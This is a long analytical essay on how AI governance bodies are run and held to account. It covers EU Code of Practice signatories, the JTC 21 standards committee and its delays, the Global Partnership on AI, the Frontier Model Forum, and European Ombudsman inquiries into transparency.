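Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

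Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list of signatories. Torchio and Goodger wrote in September 2025 that only one of the largest companies had refused to sign. Apple and Hugging Face are also missing, although both were listed for the developers' workshops, so companies could help shape the code without committing to it. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are absent too.

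The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September, with eight names gone and one added. The eight were lesser-known organisations such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so the change hardly affects how much of advanced AI the code covers. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of the code's success.

Signing the code has a practical benefit for providers. When the European Commission enforces the AI Act against signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. Enforcement began in August 2026, so any leniency that signatories gained from the code's wording now has legal consequences.

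Signatories also meet regularly with the regulator through a Signatory Taskforce, which they set up and the AI Office chairs. It is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. Joining is voluntary, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the chapters on safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

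The Taskforce does not rewrite the code, but many of the code's terms, such as an "adequate number" of outside evaluators, leave room for interpretation. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Taskforce has also discussed how developers should tell copyright holders about the programs that collect web pages for training. Writers and publishers have a direct interest in this question, but the Taskforce's members are the companies that collect the data.

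Other sectors have had no equivalent body devoted to the code since July 2025. Researchers can apply to test models as outside evaluators, but each company sets its own selection criteria. The code suggests that companies talk to affected people and consult communities, but companies decide whether to do so. The Advisory Forum gives civil society and academia only a more general channel.

The next chance to change the text is a review due by 2027. The experts who wrote the safety chapter recommended regular updates, for instance every two years, through a simpler process than the first round that would still include independent experts and other stakeholders. Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to adopt official rules for drafting such codes, to make representation fairer and the process more transparent. EU law currently has no such rules, so the AI Office could appoint new chairs for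 the review or do without them, and could again decide for itself which sectors get a workshop.

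## What shared leadership does to coordination

The chairs of the Code of Practice finished it in about ten months, partly because they did not need the participants' agreement. JTC 21, the committee that drafts European standards for AI, works by consensus. The European Commission asked the committee for standards in May 2023, and the first took legal effect in October 2026.

Sharing control can slow a body down, because each additional party that must consent to a decision can block it. It can also save time later, if people who helped write a rule are more willing to follow it.

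### Why an extra veto narrows the choice

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the argument about refusal in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group whose agreement a body needs before it can change an existing rule. Each veto player accepts only changes it prefers to the existing rule, so the body can adopt only changes that all of them prefer. Adding a veto player can shrink that set of changes or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it.

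Suppose a law requires developers to pass two outside tests before they release an AI model, and a committee is considering whether to change the number. A rights group wants nine tests, a university seven, a small company five and a large developer three. Each accepts any number closer to its ideal than two is.

| Whose consent the committee needs | Numbers of tests that all of them prefer to two |
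|---|---|
| Rights group | 3 to 15 |
| Rights group and university | 3 to 11 |
| Rights group, university and small company | 3 to 7 |
| All four | 3 |

If the committee also needed the consent of a trade association that is content with two tests, it could change nothing. But adding a second university that wanted eight tests would make no difference, because it would accept every number that the first university accepts. The committee's ability to act depends on how far apart the parties are, and especially on how reluctant the most reluctant one is. A body could therefore divide its leading posts among four sectors that broadly agree and lose very little time.

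Fritz Scharpf's "The Joint-Decision Trap" (1988) describes a related problem in West German federalism and the European Community. Governments there had to agree unanimously or almost unanimously, and when they failed, the old policy usually continued, even if it was outdated. Scharpf thought they could sometimes escape this trap by treating the decision as a common problem instead of bargaining for their own advantage.

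A slow agreement may still lead to faster action, because the people who negotiated a rule had a chance to remove demands they could not meet. This is hard to test, since those who join a drafting process are often already willing to comply. Taking part does not guarantee consent either. Some of the companies invited to the Code of Practice workshops did not sign the code.

### Who works on JTC 21

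JTC 21 has no public list of members. The 55% figure for companies and consultancies comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, for which researchers identified 143 people. They searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added people whom colleagues' posts described as involved and a few from conference profiles and similar pages.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
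|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, without a breakdown | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees.

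The researchers could not verify every claim of membership, and they missed members who don't mention their membership publicly. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership, but a consultant who sells expertise in AI standards has more reason to mention the committee online than a civil servant does.

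In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Yet only a few months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority.

How consultants were classified could explain much of the difference. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had called themselves independents, companies would make up only 38% of it. The two counts may also have covered different people. Both counts are compatible with a committee in which companies are the largest single group but have to deal with many people from outside industry.

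### One employer in several delegations

The number of people on a committee doesn't show how many separate interests it has to reconcile. Experts reach JTC 21 through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A company with a branch in a country can pay to join the national body there and ask for a place in its delegation. A company with branches in seven countries can therefore seek places in seven delegations, while a small German firm can usually seek one only through DIN.

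Each national body has a "mirror committee" that follows the European work and agrees on the country's position. National delegations take these positions to JTC 21's plenary meetings, where they vote on strategy and drafts. In the working groups, which write the drafts, experts speak for themselves or their employers. Participants are identified in meetings by name and country, so others may not know that several speakers have the same employer. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager".

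In Tsebelis's terms, seven colleagues with the same opinion are one veto player, and the other six do not narrow the choice further. But under consensus, someone has to judge whether an objection comes from an important part of the committee. Seven objections from seven countries look much more important than one objection from one company, so a firm that can send seven people is more likely to have an effective veto at all.

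The national committees that decide the votes seem to lean further towards industry. Companies supply more than half the members of the French and British committees, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members come from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the agreed national position rather than their employer's, but can influence the discussion that produces the national position.

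Many members take little part. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. When they can't keep up, the committee has fewer objections to settle and may move faster, but it gets less of the knowledge it invited them to bring.

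### How the standards fell behind

The standards were first due in April 2025. The deadline was ambitious from the start, because the Commission made its request in May 2023 and the EU published the final AI Act only in July 2024. The experts had nine months to finish the standards after seeing the final law. In April 2025 the two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026.

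The Commission issued a revised request that June, but sources disagree on the new deadline. JTC 21's secretariat gives it as August 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national officials. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The secretariat's date is more plausible, since the other would have allowed only two months.

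In the same slides, the secretariat offered three explanations for the delay. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Reaching consensus and including different stakeholders took time. Public interest had also brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard. The second explanation is a direct result of sharing control, and the third is partly one, because a committee that stuck to its usual members would have had fewer people to train. Other evidence supports these explanations, though a secretariat has reason to prefer them to poor management.

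The best-documented dispute concerned the standard for quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the law. Large American companies wanted to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who worked on both committees and spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory. Others objected that it did not fit the AI Act. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. By then the dispute had delayed the start of work by more than a year.

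The objection was sound, because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation runs its processes, while the Act regulates products. The standard also treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, a company that sells recruitment software could weigh an applicant's chance of unfair rejection against its own lost profits. The European Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable for this part of the Act.

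The companies that favoured ISO/IEC 42001 could have adopted it quickly if no one else had needed to agree. But the Commission would probably have refused to give it legal effect, and the committee would have had to start again. Other parties' power to object therefore caused much of this delay, but it also prevented a mistake that might have caused as long a delay. Some interviewees suspected companies of deliberately prolonging the argument to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no direct evidence.

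A committee can also avoid a dispute by writing a vague standard. Gornet argues that standards organisations have kept their AI standards general to avoid making hard choices about values. For instance, a standard on bias could require a company to "address" unequal error rates without stating how large a difference is acceptable. Rights groups and developers can both accept this wording because each can interpret it differently. The Commission found a related problem in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. Their main criticisms concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

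### A small group for six late drafts

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise JTC 21, intervened twice. On 30 September they stopped the committee from registering new projects that the Commission had not requested, until the committee had dealt with the public comments on the projects the Commission had requested. Between 14 and 16 October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures.

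Normally, a working group agrees on a draft and sends it to a public enquiry, in which national bodies gather comments and vote. The committee then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a final formal vote. The October package changed this in two ways:

- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.
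- If the enquiry vote was positive, the organisations could publish a standard without the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version.

The package removed two of the points at which opponents could delay a draft. They could still vote against it in the enquiry, but someone who supported most of a draft and wanted one paragraph changed could no longer count on getting that change into the first version, which companies would start to use.

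*European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported strong opposition to the decision among the specialists doing the work. A day later, MLex published a letter in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), in which the leaders of several standards projects asked for the consensus process back. They argued that the decision broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that the measures were temporary.

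The choice of drafts intensified the dispute. The fast-tracked texts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Technical decisions on these subjects probably affect people's rights the most, so rights groups had the most to lose from having fewer people draft them. The drafts were late because agreement was also hardest to reach on these subjects.

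The protest itself took up time. JTC 21's chair worked with the project leaders and the heads of the working groups to plan how to carry out the decision while taking their concerns into account, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which ETUC, the European trade union federation, helps to produce. The effects may have reached beyond Europe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* reported that the group leading global work on AI standards immediately paused as a result. The episode gives some support to the idea that people cooperate more willingly with a process when they have a say in it, although it concerns the drafters' cooperation and not companies' later compliance.

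### One standard in force

On 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, the working group on operational matters agreed unanimously on a draft of the quality management standard. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October. It was still the only harmonised standard under the AI Act a week later, when the European Parliament updated its timeline and described the other standards as under development.

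The subject that had caused the worst early dispute thus produced the first standard. The ordinary working group, not the small drafting group, agreed on the text. A small-business association chairs the working group. The European consumer body ANEC contributed from the start, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the result as a stronger safeguard for consumers. So a mixed group can reach full agreement on a text that the Commission accepts.

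The six late drafts might have been late under the ordinary process too. A quality management standard mostly sets out which procedures a company should have, and companies have used such standards for decades. Deciding when a dataset represents a population well enough is a newer and more contentious problem. The fast-track may have been a reasonable response to a problem that more meetings would not have solved, but by late October 2026 it had not yet led to a harmonised standard on any of these subjects.

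It is also too early to know whether companies that helped to write EN 18286 will follow it more faithfully than others. Even if they do, their part in writing it may not be the reason, since the presumption of conformity gives all companies a strong incentive to follow the standard. A better test would compare how well participants and non-participants of similar size carry out the requirements that inspectors find hardest to check.

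### Which delays came from sharing

In May 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were still missing. Rules for uses such as recruitment will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

The postponement changed what happens when the committee fails to agree, which is central to Scharpf's argument. Under the original timetable, companies would have faced the Act's requirements in August 2026 with or without standards, so they had good reason to want the standards finished. Once lawmakers postpone duties because standards are missing, a company that dislikes the duties can gain if the committee is slow. CMS noted that calls to "stop the clock" were already circulating in November 2025, so some participants may have expected a postponement months before it came.

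| Delay | Best-supported causes | Part played by shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management work started more than a year late | A dispute over an international standard that did not fit the Act | Large, but the objectors were right |
| The committee missed the April 2025 deadline | A deadline nine months after the final law; new and complex subjects; inexperienced drafters | Moderate |
| Drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias fell furthest behind | Hard technical questions combined with disagreement about values | Probably substantial, though hard to separate from the difficulty of the subject |
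| Smaller organisations contributed slowly | Lack of money and staff | Small; this is mainly a funding problem |
| High-risk rules start later | A political decision by EU lawmakers | Indirect, through the missing standards |

The cause of a delay matters legally too. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late. But before doing so, it should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay, according to a recital in Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act. A committee stuck on a difficult measurement problem therefore has a better claim to more time than one whose members refuse to compromise. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

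In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, legal scholars propose dividing the work by subject. The standards organisations would continue to write standards that mainly help products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would develop common specifications for other subjects in a more open and participatory way.

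Opening the process to more people does not necessarily slow it down. The Code of Practice had about five times as many participants as JTC 21, which had about 200 experts, yet the Code's chairs finished only about ten weeks late. The two are not strictly comparable, because a harmonised standard needs precise technical requirements that a code can leave open. But the contrast fits Tsebelis's argument that the number of people a body must satisfy matters, rather than the number it listens to.

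The same distinction applies to the reforms that the Commission proposed in October 2026. They would speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Those aims conflict only if the additional companies can delay a draft. Shared leadership cannot explain the Advisory Forum's late start, because the Commission alone chose the forum's members and set the timetable.

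### Governments and experts at the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) avoided most vetoes between sectors by giving governments and outside experts different jobs. Canada and France led its creation, and it began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as members. Ministers sat on a council that set its direction. Experts from universities, companies, civil society and trade unions worked in groups on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. A steering committee with members from both sides connected the council to the expert groups.

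The reports gave the experts' own opinions and did not commit the member governments. This made publishing easier, because a government that disliked a recommendation on workplace surveillance, for example, did not have to block it. But it did not have to act on it either. A body that separates advice from decisions in this way still needs governments' consent, but at a later stage, when each government decides whether to use the advice.

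In July 2024, governments announced in New Delhi that they would merge GPAI with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 members. Governments presented the merger as a way to combine their efforts, and the two organisations overlapped a great deal. The OECD had housed GPAI's secretariat from the start, its AI principles were the basis of GPAI's work, and it ran a separate network of AI experts.

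Duplicated work explains this merger better than deadlock between sectors does. Governments had been paying for two sets of expert meetings on similar subjects, often involving the same countries. Any coordination problem GPAI had was mainly between two international organisations, so giving companies or rights groups fewer places in the expert groups would not have solved it. The merger also kept governments in charge and experts as their advisers, so it is hard to see it as a rejection of the original division of labour.

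### What companies can agree on alone

If differences between sectors slow a committee down, a body with only one sector should be quicker. The Frontier Model Forum is a fairly good example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical reports and helps fund safety research without needing approval from any government, university or campaign group.

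In March 2025, 20 months after its founding, the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. JTC 21 took 29 months from the Commission's request to reach its unanimous draft on quality management, but that draft had to satisfy many more people and fit a new law. Getting six companies to agree to exchange information is much simpler, so 20 months is not especially fast.

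Part of the reason may be that companies in the same sector compete, so each has secrets to keep even though all of them want to avoid a disaster. If one laboratory discovers that its model can help an amateur build a weapon, telling the others could protect the public, but it could also reveal what the model can do and how the laboratory tests it. One sector can therefore contain several veto players, whereas several employees of the same company on JTC 21 can amount to only one.

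The Forum also limits disagreement by concentrating on serious risks to public safety and national security, such as the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks. All the large developers have reasons to want those risks under control. This focus does not include discrimination in hiring, which divided developers and rights groups during work on the Code of Practice. A mixed committee would probably have had at least one member who insisted on discussing it.

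The Forum should have an advantage on compliance, since the companies that write its guidance are the ones that would apply it. But they can also leave out anything they don't want to do. If all six later followed their own guidance, writing it may have made them more willing, or they may only have written down what they were already doing. The AI Act's standards will eventually provide a harder test, because they require some companies to do things they argued against in the committee.

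## To whom the leaders of each sector answer

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum write their guidance alone, so if it proves too weak, it is clear which companies are to blame. Blame is harder to assign when a minister, a company executive, a professor and the head of a non-profit run a body together, because each can truthfully say that the other three agreed. But leaders from different sectors may also notice a mistake, or a favour to one leader's employer, that a group of companies would have let pass.

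### What it takes to hold someone to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an employer. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can question them and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as dismissal, or informal ones, such as bad publicity.

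Accountability is incomplete when leaders report on their work without taking questions, or take questions without facing consequences. A committee that publishes a long report but takes no questions shares information but isn't accountable. The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI take questions from the General Assembly, and governments can criticise their answers. But the co-chairs need not face significant consequences, at least until their three-year terms as members end.

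A forum also has to know whom to question, but often it does not. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson preferred to judge people by what they personally contributed and what they knew at the time, which requires a record of who did what. The common alternatives are to blame whoever is in charge, even for things they could not have known, or to blame the whole group equally, which gives no single member much reason to behave better.

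### Four people who share a chair

Suppose a minister, an executive, a professor and the head of a non-profit jointly chair a body that publishes guidance on testing medical chatbots. The guidance recommends tests only in English, and a chatbot that passed them later suggests dangerous doses to patients who write in Portuguese. Whoever appointed the four co-chairs can normally replace them, but their careers depend on other people.

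| Co-chair | Who appointed them to their main job | Who can remove them from it | What they risk if the guidance fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | The head of government | The head of government and, in many countries, parliament | Questions in parliament and, in a serious case, the job |
| Executive | The company's board or chief executive | The same people | Little, unless the company loses money or reputation |
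| Professor | A university | The university, usually only for serious misconduct | Criticism from other researchers |
| Head of a non-profit | Its board | Its board, while donors can withdraw their money | The trust of members and donors |

The minister faces the most formal scrutiny of the four. Members of parliament can demand an explanation, and voters can eventually remove the government, though few people decide their vote on the quality of chatbot guidance. The minister can also respond that the guidance was a joint text approved by experts.

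A company's board judges its executives by what is good for the company, so it may reward them for guidance that causes harm. If testing in only one language saved several months of work, the board has reason to be pleased with the guidance until the harm becomes a scandal.

A professor with a secure post can contradict a government or a large donor, which is one reason to have professors on AI safety bodies. The same security means the professor may face few consequences for careless advice. Other researchers review published papers closely but seldom see a committee's drafts.

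The head of the non-profit may have wanted tests in more languages and accepted English as a compromise. Their board may think this reasonable, especially if the non-profit won something else in return. The Portuguese-speaking patients probably have no seat on that board, and may never have heard of the organisation.

Each of the four leaders therefore answers to a forum of some kind, but no forum can question all four. If a journalist asked them about the decision to test only in English, the minister might say that the professor had advised it, the professor that the company had supplied the data, and the executive that the minister had signed it off. All three answers could be true. Detailed minutes would show who proposed the decision and who objected, which would allow the kind of judgement Thompson wanted.

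### A philosopher against his own expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, chaired by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. The group's ethics guidelines came out in April 2019. That month one of its members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as "ethics washing", in which companies use ethical debates to delay binding law.

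Metzinger had worked on the group's "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, Ala-Pietilä gently asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and many industry representatives insisted on dropping the term "red lines" too. The final text listed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger also objected that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He still thought the guidelines were the best available, but wanted universities and civil society to take the debate back from industry.

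Another member, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was more positive. Writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2019), he considered the guidelines a clear benchmark for the responsible development of AI. The digital rights group Access Now, whose Fanny Hidvégi was also a member, argued that the EU had done enough on ethics and should turn to human rights law. Neither view settles who was responsible for removing the red lines. The chair made a request, industry members pressed for more, the rest of the group accepted the result, and the Commission had chosen all of them.

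Anyone could check Metzinger's count of ethicists against the published list of members, but not his account of the conversation with the chair. His article had no formal consequences. However, in June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. Metzinger's protest may have helped bring about this ban, but many campaigners and politicians also wanted one. The Act does not cover military uses such as autonomous weapons.

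### Leaving in protest

Metzinger was still a member when he complained. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it can credibly threaten to leave. The threat works only if the other members want that person to stay.

Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, having found no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also increasingly favoured banning facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance. The Partnership was unlikely to adopt that position, since companies held half its board seats.

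The Partnership on AI describes itself as independent of its partners, who contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. This answers the charge that companies control its work, but Access Now's complaint was about what the companies did internally. The Partnership can recommend that a developer consult rights groups, but the developer can ignore the advice. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum that can impose little on its members. By leaving, Access Now told the public that the arrangement had not worked, but it also gave up a place where it could question the companies directly.

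Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting of the Code of Practice in 2025. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it had warned about AI-generated deepfakes, propaganda and false information. The final code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, but this requirement did not result from the walkout, because it was already in the first draft.

Other civil society groups considered leaving but stayed. One representative told the investigators that staying allowed the organisers to "rubber stamp" the process, but that minimum standards might fall even lower without the groups. Any organisation whose consent the drafters don't need faces this dilemma. A group that does leave helps the public more if it explains what happened inside, because outsiders may otherwise learn only that it was unhappy.

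### Reasons for decisions, and terms of office

A body can reduce the need for protests by explaining why it rejects a comment. The Commission gave its reasons when it ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, so a company that disagreed could respond to a specific argument. The chairs of the Code of Practice left no comparable record of which submissions had persuaded them. A writers' association could see that its proposal was missing from the next draft, but could not tell whether the chairs had found it illegal, impractical or unpopular with developers.

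Limited terms give a body regular opportunities to replace its leaders. The co-chairs of the EU's Advisory Forum, for example, serve two-year terms, which the AI Act allows to be renewed once. Members who think a co-chair has favoured one side can elect somebody else in 2028. A co-chair in a second term doesn't face another election, but a future employer may care how they acted in the role.

Leaders with very short terms can avoid being judged on their work. The two ambassadors who chaired the UN's Global Dialogue released their summary in September 2026, and the UN named their successors in October. Governments that disliked the lack of safety proposals could not refuse to reappoint the ambassadors, because their job was over. Short terms are also hard on small organisations, which have few people to train as replacements. A representative of the trade union federation ETUC has led JTC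 21's inclusiveness task group since January 2023. Replacing the group's leader regularly might have lost too much experience to justify the added accountability.

### What the Ombudsman could do about secret affiliations

Nobody outside the JTC 21 committee can see who its members work for. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman because it wanted the Commission to apply transparency rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission had earlier told the Observatory that it "is not responsible" for what standards organisations produce or how they produce it.

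Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September and wrote that this position was hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* cites two of them. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to monitor the work of standards organisations in detail, and in 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The 2024 ruling strengthens the case for knowing who sits on the private committees that write these standards.

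In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. It objected that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also told the campaigners that it could refuse to endorse a finished standard. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months on matters such as who takes part. But it could not provide the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only the national standards body that appointed each expert.

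One of the Commission's two main reasons against opening up the process was that CEN and CENELEC sell standards, so publishing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a nearly finished text, but a much weaker one for protecting a list of employers, since nobody would treat the list as a substitute for the standard. The Commission nevertheless wrote that the effect on the organisations' business model would need assessment.

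The Commission also argued that its rules for expert groups would exclude companies that supply AI, because experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Yet employees of Google and IBM sat on the High-Level Expert Group. The Commission's 2016 rules distinguish experts who serve in a personal capacity, who must declare their interests, from organisations that openly represent an interest. JTC 21 could adopt the same distinction and retain its industry engineers.

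In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally demand of the standards organisations.

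The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, a meaningful review of the finished standards and efforts to involve civil society. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and suggested how. Her office publicised the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

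The outside review made the Commission explain itself in writing, answer detailed questions and open documents for inspection, but it did not find in the complainants' favour. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions. She also cannot investigate CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Her decision came sixteen months after the complaint and six weeks after the first AI standard had taken legal effect, so greater transparency could only help with later standards.

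If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects to a standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw its legal effect. That would hurt companies that had relied on the standard, perhaps including some that had no part in drafting it, while the people who wrote the faulty paragraph could remain anonymous.

The European Parliament and EU governments may soon be able to change this by adding a duty to publish affiliations when they negotiate the standard-setting reforms that the Commission proposed in October 2026.

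### The consultants behind the Code

The AI Office screened the chairs of the Code of Practice for financial interests, but it also hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, CEPS, to support the drafting. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

Wavestone had a 2023 agreement to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while work on the Code was under way. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year. These ties don't show that anyone slanted a summary. But people who condense hundreds of submissions decide which objections a busy chair will notice, so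 it makes little sense to screen them less carefully for financial interests than the chairs.

In the complaint to the Ombudsman that Kroet reported, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender had barred conflicting interests that might harm the work and asked bidders to declare any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion. He thought it important to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether anyone had checked. Wavestone would not say which tasks it had carried out, citing its customers' privacy.

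It is unclear what became of the complaint. In April 2026 Anjinho listed three open inquiries about AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One was the standards case, and another concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code, for instance on reporting energy use. None was about the contractors. The complaint may have ended without an inquiry, or her office may have classed it as procurement rather than AI.

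Earlier cases suggest that such complaints are hard to win. The European Ombudsman (2023) decided that further inquiries were not justified after complaints about a competition consultancy that the Commission had hired to study its merger policy, although the Ombudsman had warned in 2020 against giving policy work to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

Complaints about a single named person may be easier to pursue than complaints about a consortium, where complainants have to find out who did the work before they know whose interests to examine. In June 2026 four campaign groups wrote to the Commission about possible conflicts of interest involving Jim Hagemann Snabe, its new AI envoy. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reported that the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry by 10 September.

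### Forty older initiatives

AI bodies are too new to show whether shared leadership makes companies more accountable in the long run. The broadest evidence comes from other fields. In 2020, MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a study of 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, including the Forest Stewardship Council. It drew on about ten years of research, including a comparison of the initiatives' governance rules.

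Only five of the 40 initiatives (13%) had governing bodies that included the people whose rights the standards are supposed to protect, such as plantation workers or villagers near a mine. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives could be useful for dialogue and learning but had not been effective at holding companies accountable, protecting people from abuse or getting remedies for victims.

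The 13% figure covers only formal places, so it does not capture the influence of a union or charity that consults affected people closely. The study also had no comparison group of similar workplaces or villages outside the initiatives, so it cannot show what would have happened without them. None of the 40 initiatives was created to govern AI, but their experience is still relevant to bodies like the Partnership on AI, which also rely on companies to follow their recommendations voluntarily.

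Private enforcement had more encouraging results in a later experiment. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Laura Boudreau studied 84 garment factories in Bangladesh, where the law requires safety committees of workers and managers. A group of international clothing companies enforced this rule in a randomly chosen subset of the factories. Compliance rose and safety improved somewhat, with no sign of harm to productivity. The enforcers were all companies, so the experiment does not test shared leadership, but it suggests that voluntary bodies can change conduct when someone with buying power checks compliance.

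### Spreading blame or watching rivals

There is fairly strong evidence that sharing leadership between sectors spreads blame. Critics of the AI standards had to go to the Commission, which pointed to CEN and CENELEC, whose committee does not publish who employs its experts. The public learned how the High-Level Expert Group's red lines had disappeared only because a member wrote a newspaper article about it, and nobody had to answer for it afterwards.

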